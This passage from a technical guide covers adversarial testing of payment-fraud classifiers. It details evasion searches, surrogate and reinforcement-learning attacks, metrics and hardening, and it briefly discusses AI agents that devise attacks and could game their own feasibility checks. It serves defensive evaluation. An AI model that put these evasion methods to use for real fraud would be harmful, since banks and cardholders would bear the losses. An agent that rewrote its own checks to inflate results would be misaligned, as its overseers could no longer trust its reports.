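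FRAUD-RLA only partly follows this argument. It gives its simulated attacker an immediate verdict on every payment and measures success over as many as 4,000 attempted frauds. The example detector receives only 2,000 frauds a month from all criminals combined. An organized group might manage thousands of attempts, but a thief with a handful of cards could not.

A realistic test can allow large changes that an image-style test forbids, because a fraudster has little need to look normal to a human. An attacker who knows the model fully but can change each feature by at most 0.1 is therefore not the worst case. A better upper bound combines full knowledge with the changes a fraudster could make and afford. Carminati's white-box test comes close, since its attacker knew the whole system but could manipulate only amounts and times.

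Such a test can help a bank decide how closely to guard its model and whether its defenses depend on secrecy. In Carminati's experiments, attackers gained little from knowing only the training data or only the feature calculations, but with full knowledge they could evade detection completely. At least for that method of attack, a leak of the whole model would be far more serious than a leak of the feature list.

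A white-box test can't show how much fraud to expect, so it is a poor basis on its own for accepting more false positives. A test that limits the attacker's cards and feedback is more useful for that decision, and for choosing how many refusals should block a card. If this test finds no evasion, the testers may simply have been less skilled than a capable criminal. Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that underestimating the threat leaves a system exposed, while overestimating it can cause needless false alarms.

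Tests that ignore feasibility are quick and can help engineers find faults or compare two versions of a model. The usefulness of the resulting examples for hardening depends on the field. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that unrealistic examples protected a detector of botnet traffic against realistic attacks but helped little or not at all for text and malware. Realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate. The study didn't include fraud, so a payments team could try unrealistic examples in training but should test the result with realistic ones.

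### A threat model for the example detector

The test covers online card payments and runs on an offline copy of the example detector, with a threshold of 0.20 and no live payments. The attacker wants fraudulent purchases to score 0.20 or less while still being worth at least €50 each after any change to the amount. The attacker knows how the detector computes its features, but has no access to the trained model, its training data or any card's history. The attacker chooses the amount, time, internet connection and apparent location, and knows but can't change a card's brand and issuing country. The testing software recomputes every aggregated feature after each change. The attacker has 100 stolen cards, learns only whether each payment goes through, and loses a card the first time the detector flags it. Changes to each payment may total up to 30 points on the scale of Melo and colleagues,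 and a second run allows 65 so that the attacker can move a purchase to another of the 100 cards. A separate white-box run keeps the same controls and point limits but gives testers the full model and the card histories, to estimate the damage if both leaked. The 100 cards and €50 minimum are starting assumptions, which the team replaces with numbers from its own fraud cases.

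## Searching for transactions that the classifier misses

Once a team has a threat model, it can search for transactions that evade the classifier. It starts with confirmed frauds that were held out of training and keeps only those the classifier flags, because the others already pass unaltered. The testers then alter each flagged fraud within the agreed limits and check whether the new version passes. A held-out month of the example detector's traffic would supply 1,600 starting frauds.

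The methods differ mainly in the access they need.

| Search method | What the testers need | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scores or decisions from a copy of the model | At the start, as a baseline for the other methods |
| Greedy | Scores | To find the few changes that matter most |
| Decision-based | Many accept-or-refuse decisions | When a supplier's model doesn't reveal its scores |
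| Transfer from a surrogate | Data for training an imitation, then a few trials on the target | To estimate how much leaked data would help an attacker |
| Reinforcement learning | Hundreds or thousands of decisions | To see whether someone with many cards could learn a pattern that keeps working |

If the classifier is a neural network, testers can also follow its gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each feature would move the score. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe such methods as effective when testers have the full model. Gradient methods don't work on boosted trees, whose scores move in steps, so Zeng and colleagues don't treat their gradient attack's results on XGBoost as a measure of XGBoost's robustness. Testers with full knowledge of a tree model will probably still rely on the methods in the table.

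### Random and greedy search

In a random search, the testers draw many combinations of permitted changes, recompute the aggregated features for each and score the results. For the headphones purchase, they might draw amounts between €50 and €240 and times over the following week. They discard any combination that exceeds the attack budget of 30 points and keep the remaining ones that score 0.20 or less.

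A greedy search makes one change at a time. Suppose cutting the price to €95 lowers the score from 0.31 to 0.24, waiting until 6 p.m. lowers it to 0.27, and using a new internet address leaves it unchanged. The search keeps the lower price and tries the other changes again. Waiting until 6 p.m. now lowers the score to 0.17, and the search stops. It has scored only a handful of versions, and the testers learn that two changes were enough for the classifier to miss the transaction.

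Greedy search can fail on decision trees because some changes help only in combination. If neither a lower price nor a later hour changes the score on its own, the search may discard both. Testers can reduce this problem by trying changes in pairs or restarting the search from several random combinations.

Testers can sometimes try every combination of the values they choose to test. The attacker in the example threat model controls only four features, and ten values of each make 10,000 combinations. At the 1.2 milliseconds per transaction that Tanna and colleagues measured for CatBoost, scoring all of them would take 12 seconds per fraud, or a little over five hours for all 1,600. Recomputing the aggregates would take additional time. If none of the combinations passes, the testers know that those values contain no evasion, whereas a random search that finds nothing may have missed one.

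### Decision-based search

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, both designed for images, need only the classifier's decisions. They start from a record that the classifier accepts and move it towards the original fraud, checking at each step that the classifier still accepts it. They end with a record just inside the accepted region that resembles the fraud as closely as possible.

This takes many trials, and the search starts again for every fraud. Lunghi and colleagues consider such methods a poor model of a card thief, who has reason to limit trials and gains nothing from staying close to the original. The methods make more sense on an offline copy, where that limit doesn't apply, but computing time can still be a problem. Zeng and colleagues planned three runs per dataset. For HopSkipJump on XGBoost, they completed two on the IEEE-CIS payments, one on the loan records and none on Sparkov.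 Square Attack, a random search guided by scores, finished on every dataset, but on the IEEE-CIS data it took 21 times as long on XGBoost as on a neural network.

The search method can determine the result. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* reports four searches run on one CatBoost model that detected network intrusions. The aim was to make 737 attack records pass as normal traffic without breaking the rules of the data.

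| Search | Success | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| A2PM, which varies records within patterns set for the data | 84.5% | 0.16 |
| HopSkipJump | 48.3% | 163 |
| Boundary Attack | 12.2% | 385 |
| ZOO, which estimates a gradient from scores | 0% | 4.5 |

A team that ran only ZOO would have thought the model was safe. The fastest method was also the most successful, and it was the one designed for tabular data. The model used only four features, however, so this ranking may not hold for a fraud classifier with hundreds.

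Part of the difference may come from when the software enforced the rules. For Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, it corrected impossible values only after the search had ended, and the correction could undo the evasion. Repairing the record after every step is better because the search then continues from a feasible record. On loan records, Zeng and colleagues found more than 500 times as many feasible evasions this way as by running an unrestricted search and discarding invalid results.

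### Testing at the wrong threshold

In 2021, Cartella and colleagues ran three of the same attacks, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, and showed that the results depend heavily on a single setting. They used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. They set their XGBoost model's decision threshold to 0.192 to favor recall over precision. The model correctly flagged 82 applications in the test set, which they used as starting points for the attacks.

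All three attacks had a success rate of 0% with the attack software's default threshold of 0.5. At this setting, the software stops too early. It also leaves some records unchanged, because it treats an application that scores 0.275 as already accepted.

When the researchers supplied the true threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application. Many of the altered values were impossible at first, including 87% of HopSkipJump's and 48% of Boundary Attack's. The researchers then made the software correct impossible values each time it altered an application, and later froze four fields that an applicant couldn't edit, including age and credit history. Success stayed at 100% after each change. In one case, ZOO lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account.

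The 100% result is not an estimate for card fraud, because these were loan applications and a bank could often verify the status of a checking account. The model was also far stricter than a payment detector could be, since its precision of 42.5% implies that it flagged about 193 of the 300 applications in the test set. Cartella and colleagues report similar results on the IEEE-CIS payments but give no figures. Still, the result rose from 0% to 100% with the same model, so a team that saw only the first test could easily have concluded that the classifier was robust when the test was faulty.

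Assuming too low a threshold also hides weaknesses. If the software uses a threshold of 0.10 for the example detector, it will discard the €95 headphones purchase, which scores 0.17, even though the real detector would let it through.

Testers can catch most of these mistakes before they start searching by running a few thousand logged payments through the test copy and confirming that it flags exactly the payments the live classifier flagged. They need to explain any disagreement. The copy may have last quarter's threshold, lack a step that rescales the scores, or apply one threshold where the live system has different ones for different merchants.

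### Transfer from a surrogate model

When trials on the target are scarce, testers can do most of the searching on a surrogate model trained on the data that the attacker is assumed to have. They then submit to the target only the versions that the surrogate accepts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which start with examples from a surrogate and refine them using the target's responses.

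A fraud that evades the surrogate may not evade the target. In a side experiment, Carminati and colleagues used a neural network as the surrogate for a random forest, a model that averages the votes of many separately built decision trees. Two gradient attacks got 99% and 98% of frauds past the network, but only 16% also got past the forest, even though both models were trained on the same transactions and features. The attacks altered the aggregated features directly, so a fraudster might not have been able to submit even the frauds that evaded both models.

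Attacks may transfer better between similar models. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a test with an XGBoost surrogate and a LightGBM target, both boosted-tree models. When the target used only 25 features, the attack succeeded 35% to 53% of the time, depending on the size of the changes. The test used network traffic, where an attacker's options are different from a fraudster's.

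Cartella and colleagues also tested transfer on a production system. They used a surrogate to create 44 altered frauds and submitted them. The system accepted 6 (13.6%) automatically, without human review, but with so few trials the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 27%. The alterations lowered the scores of 35 of the 44 frauds, though usually not enough for automatic acceptance. The researchers published only these final results for confidentiality reasons, so an outsider can't tell what the transactions were or whether the system would have accepted any of them unaltered.

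Testers might aim for a lower score on the surrogate next time. Against the example detector, they might submit only versions that the surrogate scores at 0.10 or less, instead of 0.20. The lower limit allows for some disagreement between the surrogate and the detector, but fewer frauds will qualify.

A test like this needs two controls. The testers should submit the original frauds, to see how many pass unchanged, and copies with random changes of a similar size, since some frauds would pass after almost any change. They should credit the surrogate only with successes beyond those of both controls.

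### A surrogate attack on bank transfers

Carminati and colleagues ran a much larger test for their 2020 paper. They used two sets of online transactions from the same banking group, one from 2012–13 and the other from 2014–15, each with about half a million transactions. The data contained no frauds, so they added synthetic ones. They worked with the bank's experts to model these on attacks by criminals who steal a customer's login details and by malware that hijacks a customer's own transfers.

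Six detectors trained on the newer data each flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions, roughly the number that a bank's staff could inspect. In the black-box test, the attacker's surrogate was a random forest trained on the older data with different features.

The attacker fixed the amount and varied the time, trying only moments just after an earlier payment had entered or left one of the periods used for aggregated features. The payment counts and totals change only at those moments, so the attacker didn't need to try every minute of the month. The surrogate scored each candidate, and the attacker submitted the ones it accepted.

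In the first scenario, the attacker wanted to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers. The surrogate approved about 12 transfers per customer. The table shows the results alongside each detector's recall on synthetic frauds in an earlier validation test that didn't use the search.

| Detector | Recall without the search | Submitted frauds that passed | Attacks detected | Money stolen |
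|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 96% | 63% | 93% | €0.65 million |
| Neural network | 87% | 85% | 44% | €1.59 million |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80% | 69% | €1.27 million |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 100% | 0% | €2.33 million |
| Active learning | 90% | 54% | 100% | €0.34 million |
| Banksealer | 12% | 95% | 6% | €2.14 million |

The active-learning system combined an anomaly detector with a random forest and learned from analysts' feedback. Banksealer was the system the bank used at the time, with the settings its analysts had chosen. It missed nearly all the frauds that the surrogate selected, but it had already missed 88% of the synthetic frauds in validation, so the search can't have added much. The random forest's result is more informative because it missed only 4% of frauds in validation but an average of 63% of those the surrogate selected.

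With the forest, the bank detects 93% of the attacks even though 63% of the frauds pass. An attack here means the whole series of transfers from one customer's account, and it counts as detected if the bank catches any of them. If three transfers pass and the detector flags the fourth, 75% of the submitted frauds have passed, but the bank has still detected the attack.

The amounts stolen suggest that each attack ended at its first detection. At €2,500 a transfer, €650,507 is about 260 successful transfers, or a little over three per customer. If the bank caught one transfer in each of the 93% of attacks it detected, that adds 74 failures, for about 334 attempts in all, of which 78% passed. The reported 63% is lower because it averages the customers' individual rates, so an attack that fails on its first transfer counts as 0% and has the same weight as a longer one. An attacker with a 78%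 chance of success on each transfer has about a 5% chance of making 12 in a row, which is close to the 7% of attacks that the bank didn't detect.

An institution that freezes an account after the first detection therefore loses much less than the success rate per payment suggests. With the forest, the average loss was about €8,100 per customer, compared with the €50,000 the attacker had hoped for. But the attacker can switch to fewer, larger transfers. In the scenario with five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, the share of frauds that passed the forest hardly changed, at 62%, but the bank detected only 68% of the attacks and lost €8.1 million. A red team should report the share of frauds that pass, the share of attacks detected, and the amount lost.

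The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. The frauds were synthetic, the data are more than a decade old, and the surrogate learned from the same bank's customers. The researchers also point out that real institutions have more training data and retrain periodically, so the test may underestimate their detectors.

### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far search for a way to disguise each fraud separately. With reinforcement learning, testers train a program by trial and reward, so what it learns from one payment can improve its next attempt, even on a different card. This is closer to how a criminal group works through a batch of stolen cards and remembers what succeeded.

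In each round of FRAUD-RLA, by Lunghi and colleagues, a program receives the features that the attacker knows but can't change. From these it computes a probability distribution over the features that the attacker controls, including how they vary together, and draws a payment from it. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't. The program then uses proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, to adjust the distribution so that rewarded choices become more likely. It needs no training data and no original fraud to alter.

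The researchers tested the attack on simulated card payments, on a well-known set of real European card payments from 2013, and on artificial clusters of points. The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each backed by a rule that refused payments with extreme values. The researchers compared the attack with mimicry, in which the attacker copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments. The table shows the settings in which the attacker controlled the fewest features. In the simulated data, the attacker didn't know the card's or the merchant's history. In the real data, the attacker controlled a quarter of the features and knew another quarter.

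| Data and target | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

Each percentage is the average success rate over all attempts up to that point, including the early failures. For the forest on real data, averages of 57% over the first 1,000 attempts and 64% over all 4,000 imply a success rate of about 66% over the last 3,000, so most of the learning had happened by the 1,000th attempt.

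On the simulated data, the forest caught 82% of unaltered frauds and the neural network 81%, so a team that compared only their recall would have had no reason to prefer the forest. Under attack, the forest let through little more than the 18% it would have missed anyway, while the neural network let through nearly every fraud.

Tree models may not all be hard to evade. When the attacker could control every feature in the simulated data, success against the forest rose from 15% over the first 300 attempts to 75% over 4,000. Lunghi and colleagues didn't test boosted trees, but in Carminati and colleagues' black-box bank-transfer test, XGBoost let through 80% of submitted frauds, compared with 85% for the neural network and 63% for the forest.

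Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their datasets, so half the transactions were frauds. The forest had a precision of 95% and a recall of 82% on the simulated data, which means it flagged about 4.3% of legitimate payments. At that rate, the example detector would produce about 43,000 false positives a month instead of 4,990. A real institution would have to raise the threshold to avoid that, and more frauds would then pass, so the experiment may understate the danger.

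The instant verdicts and unlimited supply of cards, on the other hand, favor the attacker. The experiments also left out categorical features, such as merchant type, which this version of the attack can't handle. In the real dataset, anonymization had removed the meaning of most features, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. The results are more useful for comparing the two models under one attack than for predicting how often real fraud would succeed. The researchers say FRAUD-RLA is not ready to use against a real system.

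For a team with a realistic threat model, the early attempts matter most. The example attacker runs out of cards after 100 refusals. The cards would last for about 130 attempts if the program succeeded 24% of the time, and about 500 if it succeeded 80% of the time. The testers should plot success against cards lost, as well as reporting the rate after thousands of attempts.

The program can also train against a surrogate, a model that imitates the target classifier. *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a system that is rewarded for fooling such a surrogate. This reduces the number of trials on the target, but the results then depend on how well the evasions transfer to it.

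### AI agents as testers

AI agents could plausibly do much of this work, since it consists of writing search code, reading the results and trying again. As of late 2026, however, no published study seems to have had agents test a fraud classifier on their own. The closest work is *Claudini* (2026), in which agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and *SAGE* (2026), which uses an agent to detect fraud in tabular data.

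A team trying an agent should give it an offline copy of the classifier and no access to live payments. Separate code that the agent can't edit should recompute the aggregates and enforce the attack budget. Any search that aims only for low scores tends to find gaps in the feasibility rules, and an agent that could rewrite those rules might produce impressive results that no fraudster could reproduce.

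### What to record

An evasive transaction is useful only if somebody else can reproduce it and see why it passed. Zeng and colleagues log the model, defense, attack, random seed and attack budget for each run, along with the running time and any rules that the altered records broke. A fraud team also needs details of each individual transaction. An entry for the headphones purchase might look like this:

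| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original fraud | Case number; €240 at 2:10 a.m.; score 0.31 |
| Altered version | €95 at 6 p.m. the same day; score 0.17 |
| Recomputed aggregates | Payments in the past 24 hours fall from six to four |
| Cost and remaining value | 22 of 30 points; €95, above the €50 minimum |
| Classifier | Versions of the model and feature code; threshold 0.20 |
| Search | Greedy, with scores visible; random seed; number of versions scored |
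| Feasibility | Passed every rule, with the version of the rule list |
| Rest of the system | No other rule triggered; no identity check required |

Without the raw values, the team can't retest a transaction after an engineer changes how the system computes features from them. One fraud can produce dozens of similar evasions, and without the case number, the team might count them as separate discoveries or put near-copies in both the training and test data.

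Before filing an entry, the testers should undo each change in turn and score the transaction again. If the headphones purchase still scores below 0.20 at its original hour, the later time was unnecessary, and the entry should show only the lower price. Simplified entries make it easier to see when many evasions rely on the same weakness.

The log should also include failed attempts to evade the classifier, because 40 evasive transactions suggest a much weaker classifier if the testers started with 50 frauds than if they started with 1,600. The complete log shows how to evade the classifier, so the team should guard it as closely as the model.

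## Measuring how robust the classifier is

A log of evasive transactions shows that someone could get past the classifier. A team also needs a measurement it can repeat on another version of the model, so that it can decide whether to harden the classifier and later check whether the hardening worked.

The usual measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attacked frauds for which the search finds a version that passes. Suppose the search succeeds for 400 of the 1,600 frauds that the example detector flags in a month, a success rate of 25%. The detector still catches the other 1,200, but it also misses 400 frauds that nobody altered. Its recall under attack, or robust recall, is therefore 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly point out that accuracy equals one minus the success rate only if the model originally classified every attacked record correctly. Robust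 recall is better for comparing two models, because the success rate leaves out the frauds that each model misses without an attack.

### Choosing a metric

Any model can reach a high recall by flagging more payments, so a comparison has to hold the false-positive rate (FPR) constant. To measure recall at a fixed FPR, the team sets the threshold so that the model flags a chosen share of legitimate transactions, then calculates the share of frauds it catches. Melo and colleagues chose 1%, at which their boosted trees flagged 58% of unaltered frauds. For the example detector, 1% would mean 9,980 false positives a month, twice the present number, so its team should use the current 0.5%. The result describes only one threshold, and because boosted trees' scores move in steps, their recall could be noticeably higher or lower at a slightly different one.

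Partial AUC covers a range of thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against FPR, and Melo and colleagues take the area under it only as far as an FPR of 1%:

partial AUC = (area under the curve from FPR 0 to FPR 0.01) / 0.01.

Dividing the area by 0.01 gives the mean recall over all FPRs up to 1%, so a perfect model scores 1. Their model scored 0.42, which is lower than its 58% recall at a 1% FPR because stricter thresholds catch less fraud. The ordinary AUC averages recall over FPRs up to 100%, so nearly all of it comes from thresholds that would overwhelm a review team. The partial AUC can still improve while recall at the threshold in use stays the same, because it is also an average.

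Robust PR-AUC is the PR-AUC measured after testers replace frauds with altered versions. It suits data in which fraud is rare and doesn't require choosing a threshold, but without a threshold it can't show whether any decisions would change. When Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on a widely used set of card transactions, PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598, but no decisions changed. The metric also doesn't distinguish feasible transactions from impossible ones.

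A count of feasible decision changes fills both gaps because it includes only altered records that obey the rules of the data and receive a different decision from the original. The count is easy to understand, but it depends on how many records the testers started with and how hard they searched. It also gives a €5 fraud the same weight as a €5,000 one.

Comparing models by money lost can give a different ranking from comparing them by number of evasions. If a search finds 100 evasions worth €95 each against one model and 50 worth €240 each against another, the second model lets through half as many frauds but loses €12,000 instead of €9,500. Of the 53 attack studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only one, on credit scoring, measured success by the money a bank lost.

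Fraud losses alone leave out the honest customers whom the system stops. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, adds them in a total error cost:

cost(*t*) = *c*FP × FP(*t*) + *c*FN × FN(*t*),

where FP(*t*) and FN(*t*) are the numbers of false positives and missed frauds at threshold *t*, and *c*FP and *c*FN are the costs of one of each. The result is only as good as those two costs, and the cost of annoying a customer is hard to estimate.

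Baviskar also uses expected loss, a measure from lending that multiplies each borrower's probability of default by the amount owed and the share of it the lender would lose. On credit data, an attack that cut AUC by about a tenth raised expected loss by about 5%. But if the probability comes from the model under attack, successful evasion lowers the calculated expected loss, so a fraud team should count losses from confirmed outcomes instead.

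### How the rules of the data change the result

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much robustness results depend on how testers enforce feasibility. They used four datasets: the card transactions mentioned above, the IEEE-CIS online payments, the simulated Sparkov payments, and Lending Club loans, for which the model predicts default instead of fraud. They tested a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression.

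In their main experiment, they attacked the neural network with a gradient method, using the same limit on changes each time. They first ran it without rules, then discarded the infeasible results. Next, they built the rules into the search, repairing each record after every step. Finally, they combined these repairs with a mask that froze features the attacker couldn't control. The table gives averages over three runs for the datasets with meaningful rules.

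| Test | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: feasible changes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: feasible changes | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Sparkov: feasible changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| No rules | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Repaired during the search | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
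| Repaired, with features frozen | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

Filtering left so few feasible changes on the loan data because of a rule linking several features. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from its other terms:

instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1),

where *L* is the amount borrowed, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. The unrestricted attack alters the amount, the rate and the instalment separately, and almost never arrives at three values that fit the formula. Filtering then throws away nearly everything it produced. In the constrained search, the software recalculates the instalment after each step. If the attack has cut the amount to $9,500, the instalment becomes $315.54.

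On the loan data, freezing features with a mask raised the number of feasible decision changes from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it restricts what an attacker can alter. With repairs alone, 73% of the changes were feasible, which implies a total of about 2,830. Adding the mask left the total almost the same but made every change feasible. The mask probably froze features whose alteration had been breaking other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The attack evidently didn't need to alter those features.

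On IEEE-CIS, none of the records altered by the unrestricted attack was feasible, because they broke the rule for categories. A Visa payment should have a 1 in the Visa column and a 0 in the Mastercard column, but the attack might leave 0.93 and 0.06. The repair sets the largest value in each category to 1 and the rest to 0. With changes limited to 0.1, this always restores the original category, so the 93.7 feasible changes must have come from other features, mostly numerical ones.

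Freezing most of the useful features then cut the count to 4.3 and brought PR-AUC back to 0.412, close to its value without an attack. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative, so an attacker who can change more features might push the count above 4.3.

Much of this would not have shown up in PR-AUC. On the loan data, PR-AUC stayed at 0.105 while the feasible count went from 3.7 to 2,832.3. It had little room to fall further, because when 20% of borrowers default, a model that ranks every defaulter below every other borrower has a PR-AUC of about 0.11. The attack had therefore reversed the ranking almost completely before its records were feasible.

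The filtered PR-AUC is misleading in the opposite direction. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it equals the PR-AUC without an attack to three decimal places because none of the unrestricted attack's records was feasible, so the score reflects only unaltered data. Zeng and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of robustness. They recommend reporting PR-AUC before and after the attack, along with the feasible count and the shares of altered records and of decision changes that are feasible.

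### How the test can change which model looks best

The choice of test could also lead a team to deploy a different model. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, on all three kinds of model. On IEEE-CIS without rules, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC, 0.109, and XGBoost the lowest, 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost had the highest, 0.548, and the neural network the lowest, 0.432. On the loan data, XGBoost led without rules, but after filtering the ensemble was barely ahead, with 0.367 to XGBoost's 0.360. On the other two datasets, XGBoost led both without rules and after filtering.

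Neither ranking shows which model would best withstand a realistic attack, because the unrestricted test includes impossible transactions and the filtered one removes most of the attack. After filtering, the neural network's scores on IEEE-CIS, Sparkov and the loans were within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered data, so the filtered ranking largely shows which model works best when nobody attacks it. Zeng and colleagues didn't run the constrained search on XGBoost, the model most like a typical production system, so we don't know how it would have done.

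The network-intrusion tests in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* show a similar problem. The paper's software scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100 and gives very little weight to attacks that produce impossible records. One CatBoost model scored 83, or "very robust", against unrestricted attacks and 65 against attacks suited to tabular data. Both scores are averages over several attacks, including ZOO, which never changed a decision. Including an attack that never works raises the average and makes the model look safer. Counting only the most successful attack for each goal lowered the scores to 73 and 13.

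A fraudster will use whatever works, so a team should count a fraud as evasive if any of its searches finds a feasible version that gets past the model. It should not average the success rates of strong and weak searches.

Testers can't easily correct for an unrealistic test afterwards. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural models on tasks that included loan decisions and phishing detection. Among models with ordinary training, it found no relationship between robustness to unrestricted attacks and robustness to feasible ones, so a model's score on the first didn't predict its score on the second.

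### What FraudBench leaves uncertain

Zeng and colleagues don't state the threshold at which they counted decision changes. This matters a great deal, because attack success rose from 0% to 100% when Cartella and colleagues corrected the threshold in their attack software. The choice of threshold could also distort the comparison between models. On the loan data, Square Attack changed 2,797 of the neural network's decisions but only 290 of XGBoost's. The network's training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which tends to raise scores. If the threshold was the common default of 0.5, XGBoost may have flagged few loans before the attack, leaving fewer decisions to change.

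The count also includes changes in either direction, so a legitimate record that the attack pushes above the threshold counts the same as a fraud that it pushes below. Only the second helps a fraudster, so 2,832.3 isn't the number of successful evasions. A fraud team repeating the experiment should count only frauds that go from flagged to unflagged.

Three runs are too few to measure robustness reliably for the rarest kinds of fraud. To save computing time, the researchers kept a tenth of each dataset and used a fifth of that for testing. For the card transactions, this leaves about 5,700 test records, about ten of them fraudulent, so detecting one more or one fewer fraud changes recall by about ten percentage points. Even without an attack, the standard deviation of PR-AUC between runs was 0.189, larger than the drop the attack caused.

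The researchers also split the data at random instead of by date. A random split puts transactions from the same weeks, and possibly from the same card, into both the training and the test data. The test frauds therefore resemble the training frauds more closely than next month's frauds would.

Finally, FraudBench does not set an attacker's budget in money, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. This omission can affect which defense a team chooses as well as how the classifier scores. Kireev and colleagues found that defenses that treat every record as equally important can make a model less robust to attackers who gain more from some records than from others.

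Many other studies have similar weaknesses. Of the 53 that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered feasibility in some way, but only 13 enforced all three main kinds of rule: which features an attacker can change, which values each feature can take, and how features must relate to one another. Twelve studies used a single dataset. Of the 61 datasets in the review, 32 appeared in only one study, so researchers can rarely compare their results directly. Only 19 studies tried their attacks on a defended model, and 15 of those tested just one defense. The review left out papers mainly about defenses, so the figures on defended models describe research on attacks, not the field as a whole.

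### A fair test before and after hardening

Some results in TabularBench show how an apparent improvement can mislead. Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network called TabNet to detect phishing addresses, then trained it with adversarial examples. The share of phishing addresses it caught under attack rose from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its precision on unaltered data fell from 95.4% to 62.6%. Because half the addresses were legitimate, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 4.5% to 59%.

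The benchmark's main measure, robust accuracy, covers only the class that an attacker wants to disguise, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.986 to 0.947, so the retrained network could still rank addresses fairly well. Much of the apparent gain probably came from the network giving higher scores to both phishing and legitimate addresses.

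A fair comparison gives the original and hardened models the same false positive rate (FPR). The team sets each model's threshold on legitimate transactions from a validation period, then confirms on the test data that the two FPRs still match. If the hardened model generally gives higher scores, its threshold has to rise, and the attack software has to use the new threshold too.

The test data should come from a later period than the training data. Melo and colleagues trained a model on ten weeks of payments, tuned it on the next four and tested it on the six after that. A team also has to wait for most disputes from the test period to arrive. It should keep all versions of one fraud on the same side of the split.

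Testing the hardened model also requires new attacks, because an adversarial example exploits the weaknesses of a particular model, and retraining changes the model. If the headphones thief's €95 purchase no longer passes, an €80 purchase at noon might. Replaying the old evasions is worth doing to check whether the team has closed the gaps it knew about, but it can't reveal new ones. Melo and colleagues generated new attacks each time they updated their model. The attacks on the original and hardened models should start from the same frauds and use the same attack budget and amount of searching.

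The invented results below show how much these rules can matter for the example detector. The testers found the old evasions by attacking the original model.

| Model and threshold | FPR | Recall, unaltered frauds | Recall, old evasions | Recall, fresh attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 0.20 | 0.5% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Hardened, 0.20 | 0.9% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| Hardened, 0.26 | 0.5% | 78% | 76% | 62% |

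If a team kept the threshold at 0.20 and replayed the old evasions, it would report a 31-percentage-point rise in recall under attack, but it would also have 3,992 more false positives a month. At the same false positive rate and under a fresh attack, recall rises by 12 points, while recall on unaltered fraud falls by 2 points.

The team then has to check that the difference isn't due to chance. With 2,000 test frauds, a recall of 62% has a 95% interval of about 2 points either way, so a gain of 12 points is well outside the sampling error. With ten frauds, as in FraudBench's card data, the interval would be about 30 points either way. Training and search also involve random choices, so the team should repeat both with several seeds and report the spread. If the gain varies from 2 to 20 points between seeds, the gain of the model that the team releases could be far from the average of 12.

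## Retraining on adversarial examples

Once a team has measured how easily disguised frauds get past its classifier, it can retrain the model on those examples, still labeled as fraud. The result depends on which disguises the team uses, how many examples it includes, and how it trains the model.

### The worst-case objective

Training a classifier means looking for the model with the smallest average loss, where loss measures how wrong a score is. A common loss for a fraud with score *s* is −ln *s*, which is zero for a score of 1 and grows as the score falls. The original headphones purchase scored 0.31, so its loss is 1.17. Adversarial training instead uses the loss on the most damaging version an attacker could submit. If the best disguise within the attack budget scores 0.17, training has to reduce a loss of 1.77.

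Kireev and colleagues write this goal as a minimization with a maximization inside it. Adapted so that only frauds change, it is

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of *L*(*s*θ(*x′*), *y*) ].

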